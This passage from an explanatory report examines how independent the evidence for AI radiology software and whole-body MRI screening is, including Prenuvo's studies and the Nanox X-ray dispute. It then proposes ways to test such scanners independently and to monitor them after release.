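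People with no tie to the company wrote 49% of the papers in the earlier survey and 45% of the newer ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 16% of the newer studies were prospective, and about 24% reached level 3 or higher on the Fryback and Thornbury scale described earlier. Companies don't have to publish the clinical evidence and monitoring data that European law requires, so buyers can often check only the papers.

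More specialized surveys give similar results. In the eye-imaging review, 38% of 131 studies were independent of the manufacturer, and only 8% compared two or more products. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* found no peer-reviewed evidence for 6 of 16 products and no study of patient outcomes for any of the 16. Four of its 60 studies were prospective (Hall, 2026, *Eleven Takeaways from New Analysis of CT-Based AI for Lung Cancer Screening*). In *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology*, 42% of 26 approved products had a published external validation, and about half of the products with publications had none until after approval.

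AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that MIT researchers could link only 34 FDA-cleared AI devices, 2.5% of the total, to a registered prospective trial. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had one. The 2.5% is far below the 56% of devices for which companies reported some clinical study, because the MIT team didn't count retrospective or unregistered studies.

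A study can be sound even if the company that makes the product was involved. The company's staff know the product best, and outside researchers may have stakes of their own. The larger risk is selective publication. A company that runs five studies can publish only the two with the most favorable results, which can mislead readers even if both studies are sound.

### Who produced the whole-body MRI evidence

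Datta and eight coauthors, all of whom work for Prenuvo, analyzed what the company's radiologists wrote in their reports on 81,786 people. The analysis is good evidence of how often the radiologists flag something, but it includes no diagnoses, so it can't show how often they were right.

*Significant Pulmonary and Mediastinal Findings in Patient Driven MRI Whole Body Screening* (Fong, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) has nine authors, five from the cancer hospital City of Hope and four from Prenuvo. They reviewed 118,019 Prenuvo scans made between January 2020 and June 2025, looking only at the lungs and the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. They found 3,547 nodules and masses on 3,524 scans, about 3% of the total. The original radiologists had rated 232 of the lung lesions as potentially or highly suspicious, and 53 masses in the mediastinum were concerning for cancer. Together, these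 amount to about one suspicious finding in every 400 scans.

The outside authors could question the definitions and the statistics, and their conclusion is more restrained than the company's. Fong and colleagues note that no guideline recommends the scan and call for research on whether it reduces deaths. But the scans, the radiologists' grades and the medical histories all came from Prenuvo or its customers. The two analyses also cover many of the same scans, because Datta and colleagues used Prenuvo scans from January 2024 to June 2025. Agreement between the analyses would therefore be weak support for either, and neither replicates the other.

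Prenuvo staff also wrote most of the other studies of the company's scans, including Polaris and the Hercules abstract. *Clinical and Economic Outcomes of Whole-Body MRI Screening*, by Exuzides, Fowler and colleagues, has four authors from Prenuvo and three from Analysis Group, a consulting firm. The German and Taiwanese studies described earlier came from other institutions, so they are better evidence about whole-body MRI in general. However, hospitals that offer the scan, such as Weill Cornell, also have a stake in it.

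Durand told MedCity News that the people who wrote the *JAMA* editorial don't offer these scans themselves and that they confuse an absence of proof with proof of absence. Experience with the scans helps in judging them, and Prenuvo's studies may well be correct. But the company could supply much of the missing proof by giving outsiders access to its existing records.

Researchers could link the 81,786 people to cancer registries, with the necessary consent and ethics approval. If 1.5% of them had cancer, there would be about 1,230 cases, compared with 24 in Polaris. That would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 2 percentage points. The estimate would still be too high if some missed cancers had not yet been diagnosed, but people scanned in January 2024 now have almost three years of follow-up.

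With the images, outside radiologists could also reread a random sample, including scans that Prenuvo had called clear, and measure how often two readers agree. To check the lungs, they could find customers who had a chest CT soon after the MRI and count the nodules that the MRI missed. Fong and colleagues could not do this from the MRI reports alone.

Other researchers could repeat the MRI studies in full without Prenuvo's cooperation. Davenport told MedCity News that the scan uses no unique technology and that almost every health system can do it. Sean Raj of SimonMed objected that combining results from different machines, protocols and readers gives a mixed message, so a repeat would have to follow one company's published protocol closely. Unlike the MRI studies, a study of Midjourney's scanner can't be repeated by outsiders without one of the company's machines.

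### Nanox: an X-ray machine tested in public

Nanox, an Israeli company, went through this kind of dispute over its hardware. An ordinary X-ray tube heats a metal filament until it gives off electrons, which strike a target and produce X-rays. Nanox said it had a chip that releases electrons without being heated, which would let it build a much cheaper machine, the Nanox.ARC. It listed its shares in August 2020 and raised $165 million.

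In September, the investment firm Citron Research called Nanox a "stock promotion". It pointed out that Nanox advertised a breakthrough to customers but told investors that its FDA application would "make no new claims" about image quality compared with an existing machine, according to MobiHealthNews' *Nanox's stock falters after investor report calls its business 'a complete farce'*. A week later, another firm, Muddy Waters, alleged that Nanox had no prototype and that its machine looked like a "futuristic movie prop", according to Globes' *Second US short-seller investment firm pans Nano-X*. Muddy Waters had interviewed five radiologists, none of whom believed the company's claims.

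Both firms were short sellers, which profit when a share price falls, and neither based its report on a test of the machine. Nanox called Citron's allegations "completely without merit", according to DOTmed. That December it scheduled an online demonstration of its X-ray source at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, according to a company notice reproduced on the critic's blog Nanox Chronicles (2021). A demonstration can help to show that a device exists, but the company chooses what to scan and which images to show.

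The FDA cleared the Nanox.ARC in April 2023. The FDA (2023) file describes five small X-ray tubes that use the chip, so the machine used real technology. The clearance only allowed Nanox to sell it for imaging bones, joints and muscles in adults, as a supplement to ordinary X-rays. The tests in people consisted of images from nine healthy volunteers, assessed by one radiologist, so they could not show whether the machine finds disease. Nanox also submitted 12 scans of phantoms. The public summary marks each laboratory test "PASS" without giving the measurements.

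Nanox's claim about cost fared worse. In September 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, alleged that Nanox had negligently told investors it could mass-produce the machine for $8,000 to $12,000. According to the SEC's *Nano-x Imaging Ltd. and Ran Poliakine* (2023), the chief executive, Poliakine, had ignored higher estimates from the company's engineers. BioWorld reported that the SEC believed the true cost was at least double Nanox's figure. Nanox and Poliakine agreed to pay penalties of $650,000 and $150,000 respectively, without admitting or denying the allegations.

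The FDA has since allowed Nanox to market the machine for the lungs, abdomen and sinuses too, still as a supplement to ordinary X-rays (Imaging Technology News, 2024). There is less evidence that it helps doctors find disease. Rani (2024), in *Nanox and Israel’s Beilinson Hospital team up on diagnostic study*, described a plan to compare it with ordinary X-rays for lung and chest disease, but the results don't seem to have appeared. *Comparison of stationary digital chest tomosynthesis to portable chest radiographs* supports the general idea. Three radiologists were more confident reading the chests of 22 patients on a machine with a similar principle than on ordinary X-rays. But the study used another team's machine, and greater confidence doesn't show that the readings were more accurate.

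Nanox is struggling commercially. Quartr's *Nano-X Imaging* lists a loss of $55.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 and Nanox's decision to stop making its own chips. Six years after the dispute began, outsiders know that the machine works and that the advertised cost was probably wrong, but they don't know how many lung diseases it finds that an ordinary X-ray would miss. Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder was convicted in 2022 of defrauding investors, was a much worse case because its machines could not do most of what it had promised.

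### What a company would have to hand over

To replicate a result, an outside team needs a working machine or the raw signals from one. From finished images alone, the team couldn't tell whether the software had invented or erased a structure. For Midjourney, a good first step would be to have the same set of phantoms scanned in its own laboratory, on Caltech's scanner and on a hospital MRI machine, with only the phantoms' makers knowing what is inside them.

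The company has to supply a fixed software version. The company and the independent testers should also register the protocol in advance. Registration protects the company too, since a hostile tester could otherwise search for the one organ where the scanner does badly. The company could train the operators and approve the setup before the study starts, so that it can't blame a poor result on misuse.

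The contract must let the team publish whatever it finds. The company could reasonably have 30 days to point out factual errors or confidential engineering details, but it should not be able to block publication.

The software's developers must never see the test set, and even repeated scores can reveal information about it. Suppose a company tries 20 versions on the same 72 cancers, each version truly detects 70%, and each misses different patients. Chance typically shifts a score by about 5 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will probably score about 80%. Announcing that score would overstate the version's true detection rate by about 10 points. The testers should keep the images on their own computers, run the software there, and allow one official attempt per version.

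Cost is a serious objection to a full accuracy study, which may need more than 10,000 people, but a weak one to a test of body composition. At $50 each, DXA scans for 100 people would cost $5,000. Even with MRI scans and staff, the study would be cheap for a company planning 50,000 machines. The Sheffield team kept its costs down by using X-rays the hospital had already taken.

Companies can usually protect trade secrets and still allow independent tests. A tester needs only the software's output, so the company can supply a locked program without sharing its code. Raw ultrasound signals may reveal more about the hardware, but a confidentiality agreement can cover the design and still let the tester publish the results.

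The strongest objection to independent replication is that prototypes change quickly. A poor result from Midjourney's June machine might be irrelevant by the time its spa opens, and it would be unreasonable to demand a trial of every version. Testers could run cheap phantom checks on each major version and save the studies in people for the one that customers will use. But if the machine is changing too fast for anyone to test, the company can't yet know that it is better than MRI.

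### After release

Software can gradually lose accuracy after a good study, even if nobody changes it, as clinics buy new machines, parts wear out and different customers arrive. This is called drift. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?* reports that reviewers of the 16 lung products want hospitals to keep monitoring them after installation.

A clinic can detect some drift by scanning the same phantom every week and by counting alarms. If a clinic scans 1,000 people a month and normally flags 5%, it should expect about 50 alarms a month, usually between 36 and 64. A month with 80 would need an explanation, such as a software update or an unusual group of customers. But a steady count doesn't rule out drift, because the scanner may be missing more cancers while raising more false alarms.

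American device makers must report injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. That system catches a burn or a broken part much better than a missed cancer, because the patient is told the scan was clear and learns of the tumor a year or two later from another doctor, who may never connect it to the earlier scan.

Cancer registries can link scans to later cancer diagnoses if the company collects consent and enough identifying details at the first visit, but judging a scan's accuracy this way takes large numbers. If a clinic scans 12,000 people a year and 1.5% of them have cancer, 180 have the disease. The scan misses 36 of them at a sensitivity of 80% and 72 at 60%. If a quarter of the missed cancers are diagnosed within a year, the registry will show about 9 at the higher sensitivity and 18 at the lower, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. Twenty such clinics together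 would have about 180 or 360, and the difference would be obvious. Companies that sell similar scans could therefore learn of problems sooner by pooling their results in one registry that an outside body runs and publishes.

Midjourney's first product won't look for cancer, so its monitoring can be simpler. Every few months, an outside laboratory could use DXA to measure a random sample of customers at each spa, then publish the average error and the limits of agreement for each machine.
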